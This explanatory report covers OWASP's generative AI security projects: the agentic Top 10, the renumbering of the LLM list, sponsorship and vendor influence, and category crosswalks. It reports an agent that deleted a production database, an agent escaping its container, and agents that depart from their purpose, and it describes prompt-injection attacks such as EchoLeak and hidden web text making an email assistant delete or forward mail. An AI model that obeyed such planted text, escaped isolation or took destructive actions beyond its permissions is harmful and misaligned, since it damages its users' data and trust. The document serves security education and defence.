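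A core team of nine did much of the organising. Sotiropoulos chaired the work on the list, Keren Katz of the security company Tenable co-led it, and Ron F. Del Rosario co-led the initiative with Sotiropoulos. OWASP's official release (2025) credits over 100 people, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) mentions hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. The lower figure is safer for people who contributed substantially, and the higher one may include everyone who commented. The organisations consulted included the NCSC, JPMorgan, Airbus and the pest-control company Rentokil, so not all the comments came from firms that sell security.

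The leaders also recruited an expert review board. Sotiropoulos and colleagues named 11 reviewers, including Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and two from Microsoft's red team. According to OWASP's release, the board also included representatives of the European Commission, but none of the 11 reviewers has a post there in the leaders' account. The release may be referring to Alejandro Saucedo, whom the leaders described as an adviser to the EU rather than a representative.

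These reviewers probably caught errors that a small core team would have missed, but the review was less independent than the phrase "expert review board" suggests. Under the Project's rules, an initiative's lead decides whether to have a board and who sits on it, and the reviewers cannot block publication. The group listed on OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* page includes Wilson and Clinton, the Project's co-chairs.

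OWASP released the list on December 10, 2025, about four months after the public draft, and the leaders presented it at a summit in London.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named by the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text gives an agent the attacker's goal | EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot |
| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
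| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent uses authority it should not have | None |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An agent loads a harmful tool or component while running | An attack through GitHub's MCP tool |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT, an early agent |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | False information affects later decisions | An attack on Google's Gemini |
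| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing agent leads a person to approve something harmful | None |
| 10. Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | An agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database |

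Sotiropoulos and colleagues named a case for only six of the ten entries, so their description of these risks as "not theoretical" is too strong for the whole list. For the other four, Sotiropoulos's slides give plausible scenarios with no identified victim, such as a security agent that mistakes normal traffic for an attack and causes other agents to shut down the network. One of the named cases, involving AutoGPT, was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security rather than a criminal attack. The firm showed that a web page could get the agent to run an attacker's commands and escape the container meant to isolate it.

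There is no named case of identity abuse, but the risk follows directly from how people build these systems. Sotiropoulos describes a coding agent with a powerful GitHub login that passes a task to a less trusted agent and accidentally passes the login too. An attacker who can talk to the second agent can get it to make a private repository public. This can happen even when every model behaves normally. A developer can prevent it by issuing a separate, limited login for each task.

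The names changed between the draft and the final list, but some of the old ones still appear in OWASP material. OWASP's release uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking", although the published entry is Agent Goal Hijack, and Sotiropoulos's slides from January 2026 contain both names. The numbers did not change in these cases, so a citation that gives the number, name and edition is hard to misread.

A more serious source of confusion is a draft that the company Precize began hosting in November 2024, before OWASP launched its initiative, and that was described as work towards "the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI". Precize's *OWASP-Agentic-AI* (2024) has ten entries, with codes such as AAI001, and covers several of the same subjects as the official list, including memory, supply chains and groups of agents. Wilson is among its authors, and its editor Ken Huang later contributed to the official list. But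 its licence section assigns the project to the AI & Cloud Governance Council. The draft is not an earlier edition of OWASP's agentic list, though a reader who finds it through a search engine could easily think it is. Some influence is likely, given the overlap in people and subjects.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reported that the initiative was launching an Agentic Research Council in June 2026 because agents were developing faster than security research and standards. In September, OWASP announced that the Project had also received a donation of the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help developers enforce limits on running agents.

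### A component or an actor

Wilson said in December 2025 that the LLM list would continue as a regularly updated resource alongside the new agentic list. The two cover overlapping technology, and the 2026 edition separated them by the model's role. The LLM list covers a model as a component of an application, and its entry on excessive agency refers readers to the agentic list when the model is, as Invicti puts it, "an actor in its own right". Lambros, who co-led the 2026 edition, had made a similar distinction when the agentic list came out, associating LLM security with single interactions and agentic security with models that can plan, persist and delegate.

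The distinction between components and actors works well at the extremes. An email assistant that only summarises messages is a component, because its output goes to a person who decides what to do. It is an actor if it sorts the inbox overnight, keeps a record of the user's habits and uses a calendar agent to move meetings. A mistake in one step can then affect the next before anyone sees it.

The version with a single delete tool falls between them. It can cause damage, but it has no long-term memory and no other agents to instruct. The LLM list already covers it under excessive agency, although that entry is about actions and the list is meant to be about components.

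EchoLeak shows a deeper difficulty, which is that a team has to classify an application by everything it can do, including actions no legitimate user has ever requested. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, the user only asks Copilot to summarize an email thread, but hidden text in the thread makes it compile earlier messages and attachments and send them outside the company. The attacker used the model as an actor even though the user was treating it as a component.

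Much of the agentic list describes familiar weaknesses in a new setting. Goal hijacking usually starts with prompt injection. Memory poisoning resembles the document poisoning in the LLM list's entry on vectors and embeddings, and unexpected code execution can result from improper output handling. The agentic list adds the most on systems where several agents share credentials, exchange messages or pass on each other's errors.

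The boundary is therefore more useful to volunteers deciding which group should write about a subject than to a team securing an application. The team can use the LLM list for everything that contains a language model, and add the agentic list once the model can act, keep memories or hand work to other agents. It should check whether the agentic list applies again after product updates, since a supplier can make a component able to act by adding one tool.

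### The AI Exchange and OWASP's other AI projects

The Project covers generative AI, which excludes many other AI systems. A bank's fraud detector or a hospital's image classifier may contain no language model, but attackers can still poison its training data or design inputs that fool it. The notes that Rob van der Veer began collecting in 2022, which became the AI Exchange a year later, also cover these systems.

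OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes the Exchange as more than 300 pages on threats and controls for every kind of AI, and on privacy. Van der Veer leads the Exchange with Aruneesh Salhotra and Behnaz Karimi. He is chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group, which donated the initial framework, according to OWASP's *Connect with us*.

The two flagships work differently. The Project has many groups, each with its own documents, while OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* calls for a single coherent publication and discourages separate ones. The Exchange's editors update it continuously and screen applicants to the authors' group, but anyone can suggest a change. They have put much of their effort into formal standards, contributing 70 pages to a European standard for the EU's AI Act and 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security.

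That work may affect companies more than any top ten list does, because a standard that supports a law can shape what a company must do to comply. The charter's stated aim is to drive standards without setting one, but the Exchange's website informally calls the publication "the standard in AI security".

Contributors to the Exchange must also label any work they made with substantial help from AI and explain how they used the AI. OWASP requires this of anyone who submits such work, and the rule would have applied to the draft Wilson made with ChatGPT.

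Two other projects do work that neither flagship is well suited to. The Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) gives developers and auditors requirements to check, at three levels of strictness. It relates to the LLM list much as the ASVS relates to the web Top 10. OpenCRE, which van der Veer also helped found, links related requirements in different standards so readers can move from one standard to another.

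The overview sensibly recommends the LLM list for quick awareness, the AISVS for an audit and the Exchange for working out how to secure a system. But its example of what the LLM list deliberately omits, "the security of prompts", is misleading, because the 2025 edition had an entry on leaked system prompts and the 2026 edition has a broader one on hidden context.

The overlap has some benefits. Some people, including Lambros and formerly Sotiropoulos and Dunn, work on both flagship projects, so they can carry ideas and corrections from one to the other. Separate groups can also try different methods, and a mistake in one document won't necessarily spread to the others. An experienced security architect can use the Exchange to understand a threat, the AISVS to write a test and the LLM list to explain the problem to colleagues.

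The arrangement is mostly confusing for a newcomer. Someone who wants OWASP's advice on prompt injection can start with the LLM list, the agentic list, the red-teaming guide or the Exchange, and has no easy way to tell which is the most current. The problem is growing, because the Exchange's plans for 2026 included new material on agents, red teaming and a step-by-step guide for organisations, and the Project already publishes on all of these subjects. The advice on where to begin is on the Exchange's own website, and it recommends the Exchange to most people who need to secure a system.

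## Who contributes, who pays, and how vendor influence is limited

Volunteers write all of this guidance, and many of them work for companies that sell AI security products. The credits for version 1.1 of the LLM list, from October 2023, are the most detailed record of the volunteers. OWASP named 96 people there and gave an employer or other affiliation for 76. It also claimed over 125 active contributors, so about 30 are unnamed.

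The table groups those 76 entries by each organisation's main business. Each person counts once, so three people from HackerOne make three entries.

| Type of organisation | Entries | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, software and hardware companies | 25 | 33% | AWS (4), Microsoft (3), SAP (2) |
| Security product vendors | 19 | 25% | HackerOne (3), Contrast Security (2), Snyk |
| Consultancies and service firms | 18 | 24% | EPAM (3), Accenture, Coalfire |
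| Universities | 2 | 3% | McMaster University |
| Specialist AI model developers | 1 | 1% | Cohere |
| Others and unclear | 11 | 14% | AI Village, iFood, SumUp |

Some of these classifications are debatable. F5 and Cisco are in the first row because they are mainly networking companies, but both also sell security products. Counting them as security companies would move three entries and leave the top two groups with 22 each. Most of the consultancies specialise in security, so roughly two fifths of the entries belong to organisations that make their money from security products or services.

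The 20 people without a listed affiliation could change these findings, since some of them may have had something to sell. One of them, Itamar Golan, was chief executive of Prompt Security when OWASP announced it as one of its first sponsors in November 2024. He said the company had supported the work from the start.

### Who was missing

None of the 76 entries is for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. AWS, Microsoft, Google, IBM and NVIDIA, which also build models, have ten between them. Cohere has only one, but it belongs to Ads Dawson, who led version 1.1, so counting entries understates the company's influence. OpenAI's absence is the most serious, because several attacks cited in the document were on ChatGPT and its plugins, and OpenAI's engineers knew what the company had already tried and what it planned to change.

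Academics were almost as scarce, and so were people from companies that buy security products but don't sell them. The food delivery company iFood and the payments company SumUp are two of the few such companies listed. The list includes no hospitals or government agencies. Buyers would have been useful reviewers because they have to pay for the recommended safeguards and work with them.

OWASP's page for the 2026 edition credits "hundreds of AI security experts" without naming them, so the leaders' employers are the easiest to compare over time. In October 2023, Steve Wilson worked for Contrast, a security vendor, and Dawson worked for an AI developer. By 2026, Wilson was chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company, and his co-lead was Rock Lambros. OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* lists Lambros as director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, the agent-security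 company. The leadership had therefore moved closer to the security industry, although the volunteers behind the agentic list had meanwhile consulted buyers such as JPMorgan and Airbus.

### What the membership figures count

A contributor has written, reviewed or voted on something, while a "member" of the Project may only have clicked a button on a social network. The basis for counting members has also changed over time.

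| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| "Early 2024" | Nearly 8,000 | "Active community members", undefined |
| November 2024 | Over 5,500 | Community members, undefined |
| February 2025 | Over 10,000 | Slack, LinkedIn and newsletter combined |
| March 2026 | Over 25,000 | Members, undefined |
| September 2026 | Over 30,000 | Members on LinkedIn |

The first figure, from OWASP's history of the Project, probably has the wrong date. If the date were right, the community would have shrunk by about 30% before November and then almost doubled in three months. In Springett's mailing list thread about flagship status, Scott Clinton put growth at 38% a quarter in February 2025. At that rate, a community of 10,000 would have had 8,000 members about two months earlier, around the end of 2024. The history also gives over 600 contributing experts and 130 companies for early 2024, but the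 November announcement gives 500 and 110, so the history's figures again make more sense for the end of the year.

Clinton's total of 10,000 counts a person three times if they used all three channels. If everyone used all three, the total would represent about 3,300 people. OWASP (2026) did not explain its March figure of 25,000. In September, OWASP specified that the 30,000 were on LinkedIn, so the March and September figures may not be comparable.

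The totals reasonably measure the Project's audience, but they don't show how many people checked a document. Even 600 contributors would be only 2% of 30,000.

### Why the Project looked for its own money

When the Project started its sponsorship programme in November 2024, OWASP said that the foundation provided limited operational resources. The foundation's accounts are consistent with this. OWASP's *Management Report (with Dashboard)* (2025) puts project expenses for 2025 at $263,086, which would be about $1,050 each if divided equally among more than 250 active projects. Staff also support the projects, but conferences account for half of the foundation's spending and bring in 74% of its income.

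The accounts are unaudited, but their 2024 totals of $4.34 million in revenue and $3.6 million in expenses match the tax filing figures in ProPublica's *Owasp Foundation Inc*.

The programme began with Gold, Silver and Corporate levels, the last of which was for companies that already sponsored the foundation. Two levels remain, and OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* gives these annual prices:

| Company | Gold | Silver |
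|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 employees | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Up to 1,000 employees | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Startup with less than $30 million in venture funding | $22,500 | $7,500 |

If a larger company buys a sponsor, the fee rises to match the new owner's size. The Project's fees are high by OWASP's standards. OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* lists Gold support of the entire foundation at $15,000 a year, less than half what a large company pays for the same title at the Project.

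In return, according to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsors receive a page of their own, a badge for their marketing, discounts on events, joint webinars and access to the Project's media partners. Their logos go on the website and in every document or other asset the Project produces. The money pays for operations, outreach, education and some research. OWASP gives data gathering as an example of this research, so companies with an interest in the ranking may also help fund the evidence used to check it.

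### How much the sponsors bring in

The foundation doesn't list the Project separately in its accounts, but donations to all OWASP projects rose from $235,169 in 2024 to $500,720 in 2025. In its *2025 draft budget*, the foundation forecast an increase in overall donations and attributed it mainly to project sponsorships. But it had budgeted only $235,000 for project donations, less than half of what it received.

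The Project probably accounts for much of the increase. It named 11 sponsors in November 2024 and nine more in April 2025 (OWASP, 2025). At current list prices, those 20 companies would pay a total of at least $150,000 a year if all were Silver startups, and $700,000 if all were large Gold sponsors. The total for all projects is too low for the 20 companies to have paid an amount in the upper part of that range in 2025, unless some of them paid in 2024.

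Some of this may not be new money for OWASP. Project donations rose by about $266,000 in 2025, but income from the foundation's corporate supporters fell by about $154,000, from $500,516 to $346,868. Companies may have moved their support from the foundation to a project that offered better publicity in a fashionable field. This is a guess, because the accounts don't identify the donors. Such a shift would matter to the foundation because its general income pays for services that less popular projects also need.

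In 2025, projects received almost twice as much in donations as the foundation spent on them, but $209,396 of the donations, or 42%, arrived in December, when there was little time to spend them. Under the terms on OWASP's general donation form, the foundation keeps 10% of a restricted gift for administration and can put any balance left after a year to other uses. If the same terms apply to sponsorship, the Project gets $31,500 of a $35,000 payment and has a strong reason to spend it within a year.

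Project donations continued to grow in 2026, reaching $266,020 from January to May, compared with $121,291 in the same months of 2025, according to OWASP's *Management Report (with Dashboard)* (2026). The foundation spent $157,523 on projects in those five months of 2026, including $95,173 on summits and $32,868 on services such as design, technical writing and translation. These figures again cover every OWASP project. They suggest that sponsors' money is more likely to pay for summits than for writing the guides, which volunteers still do.

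### How a vendor could benefit at every step

Employees of a company that sells a filter for detecting prompt injection could volunteer to write the entry on prompt injection and then vote on where it should rank. Thousands of potential customers would then read, in a guide carrying the company's logo, that prompt injection is the leading risk. Those who looked for protection as a result would find products that address it listed in the Project's directory.

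Everyone in this example can be honest. People who work on one problem every day naturally come to think it important, and they know more about it than most reviewers. They may also find it easier to imagine a technical product as the remedy than to imagine that the customer should do without the feature.

Each part of the example has a counterpart in the Project. In the March 2026 announcement, Fujitsu said it had contributed to OWASP's guidelines and used the Project's mappings to develop its own scanners for agents and language models. Straiker, another sponsor, quoted its chief architect as an active contributor. Palo Alto Networks contributes to the lists and hosts an interactive version of the OWASP list on its website, next to an invitation to explore its security toolkit.

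The directory was first published in October 2024 as the AI Security Solutions Landscape, a month before the sponsorship programme. It arranges products and open-source tools by the development stage at which a team would use them and by the risks on the LLM list. By September 2026 it had become an interactive directory with separate views for generative AI, agents and red teaming. OWASP has called its solutions guide "vendor-agnostic", which is fair if it means that no single company controls the contents, though the guide is still useful advertising for everyone listed.

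OWASP (2026) also promoted a guide to evaluating companies that sell AI red teaming. Cobalt, a sponsor since 2025, sells security testing for AI systems. Such companies know which questions a buyer should ask, but they benefit if the guide's criteria favour the kind of testing they already offer.

Sponsorship can make a payment look like an endorsement. On OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters*, the description of Straiker claims "99% detection accuracy" without explaining how this was tested. The claim is the company's own, but it appears under OWASP's name. Trend Micro's *Top 10 for LLM & Gen AI Project Ranked by OWASP* describes the company's Gold sponsorship as combining its security expertise with OWASP's collaborative work. Companies become Gold sponsors by paying, but a customer could easily conclude from this description that Trend Micro had earned the title through its research.

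Nearly all the sponsors sell security products or services. All of the first 11 did, and the only clear exception among the nine added in April 2025 was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These vendors compete with one another, but they all gain when companies worry more about AI security and spend more on it.

### Two suspicious rankings

Critics of vendor influence could easily point to excessive agency, the entry closest to the business of Lambros's employer. It rose from sixth to third in the edition he co-led, and Zenity's co-founder then said in the Project's press release that the result showed companies where to start.

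This is a weak example, though, because the recorded incidents supported the voters' high ranking. Lambros had one vote among hundreds, but he had more influence over the method than an ordinary voter because the leads chose how to weigh votes against incidents and explained the results. He is also a former CISO who has run security programmes for large companies, so his experience goes beyond his current job.

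Prompt injection is a better example of how the list might look if vendors were distorting it. Several sponsors, including Lakera and Prompt Security, sell protection against prompt injection, and it kept first place even though it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. The leads then offered an untested explanation for the low number of incidents.

But prompt injection also ranked first in 2023, more than a year before the Project had paying sponsors. And the NCSC, which does not sell filters, considers it a serious weakness that developers may never eliminate. Experts free of vendor influence could easily have produced the same ranking.

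The entry's advice is also hard to read as a sales pitch, because a developer can take all five measures that OWASP suggests in version 1.1, including limited access and user approval, without buying a security product.

### What the safeguards cover

The Project's Creative Commons licence lets anyone adapt its documents, even commercially, if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. A university that distrusts the sponsors could remove their logos and rewrite an entry, but most readers would still go to OWASP's version.

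Public review can catch obvious advertising, because anyone can comment on a draft and competitors have good reason to object if an entry describes only one company's solution. Reviewers are less likely to notice when a draft leaves out a risk, or a remedy that nobody sells. The low vote for misinformation in 2026 may be an example, since few security products can check whether a chatbot's answer is true, but the voters' habit of thinking about attackers could explain it equally well.

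Competition among vendors has the same limitation. A company that wants buyers to spend first on filters has to argue with one that favors better control of agents, and the limit of ten entries means they cannot both get everything they want. Their competing preferences may partly cancel out, but they still share an interest in a larger market. The Project would need more contributors who have to pay for security to balance that interest.

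OWASP says that sponsorship does not affect the Project's governance. This seems right in the narrow sense that sponsors get no vote for their money. Any one sponsor's threat to leave would also have limited influence, because the largest fee, $35,000, was only 7% of what OWASP projects received in 2025, although it would be a larger share of the Project's own income.

Sponsors' employees can propose an initiative, join the core team and gain a binding vote like anyone else. OWASP's rules for the Project don't limit how many leaders may come from one company or provide a procedure for declaring an employer's interest in a decision. The board that deals with sponsors also settles disputes about content, so assigning those disputes to a separate person or committee would be an improvement.

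OWASP's *Conflict of Interest* policy (2024) requires every participant to declare actual or perceived conflicts and to step away from related discussions and decisions. Taken literally, this would remove much of the Project's expertise, since an employee of a company that sells prompt injection filters could not discuss prompt injection.

The policy's detailed procedure is much narrower. It covers directors, principal officers, employees and members of committees with powers delegated by the board, and only if they have a financial interest in an organisation that does business with OWASP or is negotiating to do so. Its main purpose is to stop insiders from profiting from the foundation's contracts. It would not normally cover a volunteer who drafts an entry that helps sell their employer's software.

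The foundation's global board repeats the basic conflict-of-interest rule at its meetings. OWASP's *March 2026 Videoconference* (2026) notes that directors come from many competing organisations and must disclose conflicts and withdraw from the related discussion and vote. Withdrawal is sensible for a board of seven deciding on a budget, but disclosure is more practical for hundreds of volunteers writing about their own specialty. Each entry could name its authors, their employers and any product those employers sell against that risk, so readers could consider those interests when judging the text.

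### Evidence that would show bias

A contributor's employer gives readers a reason to check the work, but it does not show that the work is biased. Security vendors employ many of the people who understand these attacks, and a list written without them would probably contain more mistakes.

The most direct evidence of vendor influence would come from the votes. The Project could ask voters what kind of organisation they work for and publish the results by group, without names. If people who sell filters ranked prompt injection first while buyers and academics ranked it sixth, the order would depend heavily on who voted. The vendors might still be right, because they see more attacks. The gap would be more worrying if recorded incidents and independent tests supported the buyers' ranking.

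The text's edit history could be just as revealing. Volunteers make many of their changes on GitHub, where a researcher can see who added or removed a passage. One change in favour of an employer's product would mean little, but it would be strong evidence of vendor influence if vendors' employees regularly replaced advice about free design changes with recommendations to buy products, especially if fellow volunteers had objected and the leads had overruled them.

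The directory is easier to test because it involves yes-or-no decisions. OWASP (2025) invited anyone, vendor or not, to suggest a tool. An outsider could compare how often the Project accepts products from sponsors and from other companies, how long each group waits, and who appears first in the results. If the Project treated similar products differently depending on whether their makers had paid, a general assurance of neutrality could not explain the difference.

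## Using the categories as a shared vocabulary

The Project's directory sorts products by the risks on the LLM list, and security teams sort much of their own work the same way. A tester, a developer and a buyer who all use the term "excessive agency" can pass a problem to one another without explaining it again, but only if they mean the same thing by the term. However, OWASP has renumbered the list twice, and a single event can fit several categories.

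### Findings, threat models, contracts and tools

If a tester sends the email assistant a hostile message and it deletes the inbox, she can label the finding "LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency" in her report. The developer then knows to look at the delete tool's permissions, and a manager can group the finding with similar ones from other applications. The label helps with filing the problem, but the developer needs the prompt and the resulting action to reproduce it. Respan, which sells automated tests of AI agents, attaches to each confirmed finding the prompt that worked, the reply or tool action that followed, and identifiers from OWASP and from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

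Some categories require more access than a tester has. Anyone who can chat with the assistant can try prompt injection, but testers can't reliably learn from a conversation where the model came from or who altered its training data. Respan therefore recommends sorting the tests by the access they need and marking any category that nobody could test as "untested", because readers will otherwise take an empty row for a pass.

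The categories are also useful before a team has anything to test. A threat model describes what could go wrong with a system and how. Respan suggests drafting one by going through the ten entries and naming the feature that makes each one possible. For the email assistant, incoming mail allows prompt injection, the delete tool allows excessive agency, and the loop of repeated model calls allows unbounded consumption. If the team can't find a feature for vector and embedding weaknesses, it should check how the mailbox search works before crossing the entry off, because the search may well compare embeddings.

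The categories are harder to use in purchasing, because a promise of "compliance" with the list means very little. The buyer has to turn each relevant entry into something checkable. For excessive agency, the contract could require that the assistant's login cannot delete mail, or that the mail server itself lists the messages and asks the user to confirm before deleting them. TrustAtlas's *OWASP LLM Top 10* offers a quicker method, matching the eight dimensions on which the site scores AI vendors to the ten entries of the 2025 edition. TrustAtlas describes the match as its own interpretation, which OWASP has not formally adopted, and tells buyers to treat a weak score as a reason to ask further questions. A strong score also warrants questions, because it describes the vendor in general and not the permissions of the particular assistant.

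Two testing tools can both claim to cover prompt injection even if one types hostile prompts into a chat window and the other plants hidden text in documents that the application will retrieve. Only the second tests whether such hidden text can make the application empty a user's inbox. Buyers can use OWASP's guide to evaluating red-teaming companies to compare their methods, depth of coverage and reporting.

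Vendors' claims about filters that block attacks also need care. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that vendors often advertise that their filters catch "95% of attacks" or similar, which he calls a failing grade in web application security. If an attacker sends 100 hostile emails and the filter performs as advertised, about five will get through, and the attacker needs only one.

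### A number needs a year

The table follows every entry through the three editions. It uses the merges and splits that Respan traced.

| 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | Same name and number throughout |
| LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Up four places in 2025 |
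| LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM03 Excessive Agency | Took over what a plugin may do |
| LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM03 Supply Chain | LLM04 Supply Chain | Took over where a plugin comes from |
| LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Extended beyond training |
| LLM04 Model Denial of Service | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Added runaway costs and model theft |
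| LLM09 Overreliance | LLM09 Misinformation | LLM07 Misinformation | Moved from the user's trust to the model's output |
| None | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | New in 2025, renamed and widened in 2026 |
| None | LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | New in 2025 |
| LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Renamed in 2025 |
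| LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | Split between LLM06 and LLM03 | Split between LLM03 and LLM04 | Lost its own entry |
| LLM10 Model Theft | Part of LLM10 | Part of LLM06 | Merged into Unbounded Consumption |

LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. Only LLM01 has kept its meaning across all three editions. The 2026 edition has the same ten categories as the 2025 edition, one of them renamed, but only the first two kept their positions, as Respan notes.

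Publications about the list already mix its editions. In its table of the 2026 entries, Cyber Security News lists unbounded consumption as LLM10, its 2025 number. A company that copied that number into its ticketing system would send a problem with runaway bills to whoever deals with output handling. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that writes security guidance for cloud computing, organized its advice by the entries in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*. One of its headings combines the 2025 number for supply chain risks with the 2023 name, which is harmless by itself because the name makes the subject clear.

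The safe way to cite a category is by number, year and name together, as in "LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency", so that if somebody mistypes one part, readers can catch the mistake from the others. Old findings should keep their original label, with the new one added beside it, because the categories changed in scope as well as position. A leaked system prompt from 2025 fits under hidden context exposure today, but the 2026 entry also covers leaked descriptions of an application's tools, which most testers in 2025 would not have filed under system prompts. A chart of "LLM09 findings" from 2023 to 2026 would be even more misleading, because it would combine overreliance and misinformation with weaknesses in document search.

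### One empty inbox under three editions

A user asks an email assistant to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to delete the user's mail. The assistant has a tool for deleting mail and does not ask for confirmation, so it empties the inbox within seconds.

The deletion matches four of the ten entries in OWASP's 2023 edition. OWASP gives almost exactly this case as an example of prompt injection. The deletion also fits excessive agency (*LLM08*), where OWASP lists a plugin that deletes a user's documents without confirmation. The plugin had insufficient access control, which is insecure plugin design, and the application acted on the model's output without scrutiny, which is OWASP's short definition of insecure output handling.

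The 2025 edition has no plugin entry, which leaves three categories. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, OWASP tries to separate excessive agency from output handling, which it describes as a matter of insufficient scrutiny of what the model produces. Yet the same page recommends checking every request to another system against security policy as a remedy for excessive agency. Such a check is scrutiny of the model's output, so a tester could defend either label.

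In the 2026 list, the same three entries apply as LLM01, LLM03 and LLM10. Two entries on the agentic list also apply, because hidden text gave the assistant a new goal (Agent Goal Hijack) and the assistant then used a permitted tool harmfully (Tool Misuse and Exploitation).

None of these entries describes the loss of the mail, which is what the victim would complain about. Sensitive information disclosure doesn't apply because nobody else read the messages, and the list has no entry for data that an assistant destroys.

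The way to avoid arguing over the one correct label is to stop looking for it, and record the cause, the weakness and the effect separately:

| Field | Question to ask | Answer for the empty inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What set the event off? | Hidden instructions on a web page: Prompt Injection, LLM01 in every edition |
| Enabling weakness | What could the developer have changed so that the same cause did no harm? | A delete tool that needs no confirmation: Excessive Agency, which is LLM08:2023, LLM06:2025 or LLM03:2026 |
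| Effect | What did the victim lose? | The contents of the inbox: no matching entry, so plain words |

An event can have several weaknesses, and a field can stay "unknown" until somebody investigates. If a ticketing system accepts only one code, the main weakness is usually the best choice because it shows who has to fix something. Incident counts should cover one field at a time, because adding causes and effects into a single total would count the same event twice.

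Changing the example shows why the fields need to be separate. Suppose there was no hostile web page, and the assistant deleted everything because it misread the user's request to clear out old newsletters. The cause is then the model's mistake, but the weakness and the effect are the same as before. This fits OWASP's definition, under which excessive agency permits damage "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The two events should therefore be grouped together when counting weaknesses, even though they have different causes.

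The effect can also change while the rest of the attack stays the same. OWASP's 2023 example of excessive agency was a mail plugin that could send messages as well as read them, so a hostile email could get the assistant to send spam from the user's account. In the 2025 version, the hostile email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Both attacks use the same unneeded send function. A single event can also have two effects. Willison imagines an email that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password reset messages and then delete them, which gives the thief the messages and removes the owner's evidence of the theft.

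Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who led the Data Collective for the 2025 edition, uses a related method in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*. His collection of 50 incidents records where in a system each attack started, how it spread, where the harm appeared and where detection failed. These locations come from a seven-layer model of AI systems called MAESTRO, so they complement the three fields. The record of failed detection is worth copying, because a company can fix the delete tool and still have no way of noticing the next attack.

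### Crosswalks to ATLAS, CWE and NIST

Many companies already organize their security records by another framework, and a crosswalk between the two lets them add the LLM list without starting again. The 2025 edition spread its references to other frameworks across the entries. The 2026 edition replaces them with one appendix that, according to Invicti, matches all ten risks to nine frameworks and names the version of each. Naming the version prevents a reference from changing meaning unnoticed when MITRE or NIST revises a framework.

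Three of the families in the appendix divide the subject differently. ATLAS lists techniques that attackers use. CWE lists software weaknesses, whether or not anybody has attacked them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets out what an organisation should do, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage, and NIST AI 600-1 applies it to generative AI. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* describes OWASP's lists as covering what can go wrong, ATLAS how adversaries do it, and NIST's framework how to build an organisation that manages the risk.

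The empty inbox would therefore produce three different records, all useful but not equivalent. In ATLAS, it is the technique LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). In CWE, the obvious candidate is CWE-250, a program that runs with more privileges than it needs. NIST's framework has no code for the event and leads instead to questions such as who approved the assistant's access to the mailbox and whether anybody had measured how it behaves under attack.

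The first problem with a crosswalk is that it hides this difference in units. Misinformation is the clearest example, because a model can give a false answer without an attacker provoking it. Any attack technique listed beside that category therefore covers only part of the risk.

Crosswalks also don't show how strong a match is or in which direction it holds. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal project, links its category for manipulated input to two entries from the 2025 edition, one agentic entry, two ATLAS techniques and a technique called Obfuscated Files or Information from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. An attacker may disguise a hostile prompt, but most obfuscated files have nothing to do with language models, so a team that followed the link backwards would file ordinary malware under prompt injection.

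NIST has a method for recording how mapped categories relate, for instance whether they are equal, one contains the other, or they merely overlap. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) applies the method to the web list, where broken access control "intersects with" a control for continuous monitoring, with a strength score of 3. Readers can see from this that monitoring doesn't solve the problem, which they couldn't see from a table that only listed the two names side by side.

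The Project's largest crosswalk is a separate tool that Guilherme Junior created. Version 2.0.0 linked 41 entries from three OWASP lists to 20 frameworks. It still used the 2025 edition of the LLM list, so its numbers don't match the current ones. By September 2026, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) covered 51 entries from four lists and 25 frameworks. This makes up to 1,275 pairs, and each must be reviewed whenever its entry or framework changes.

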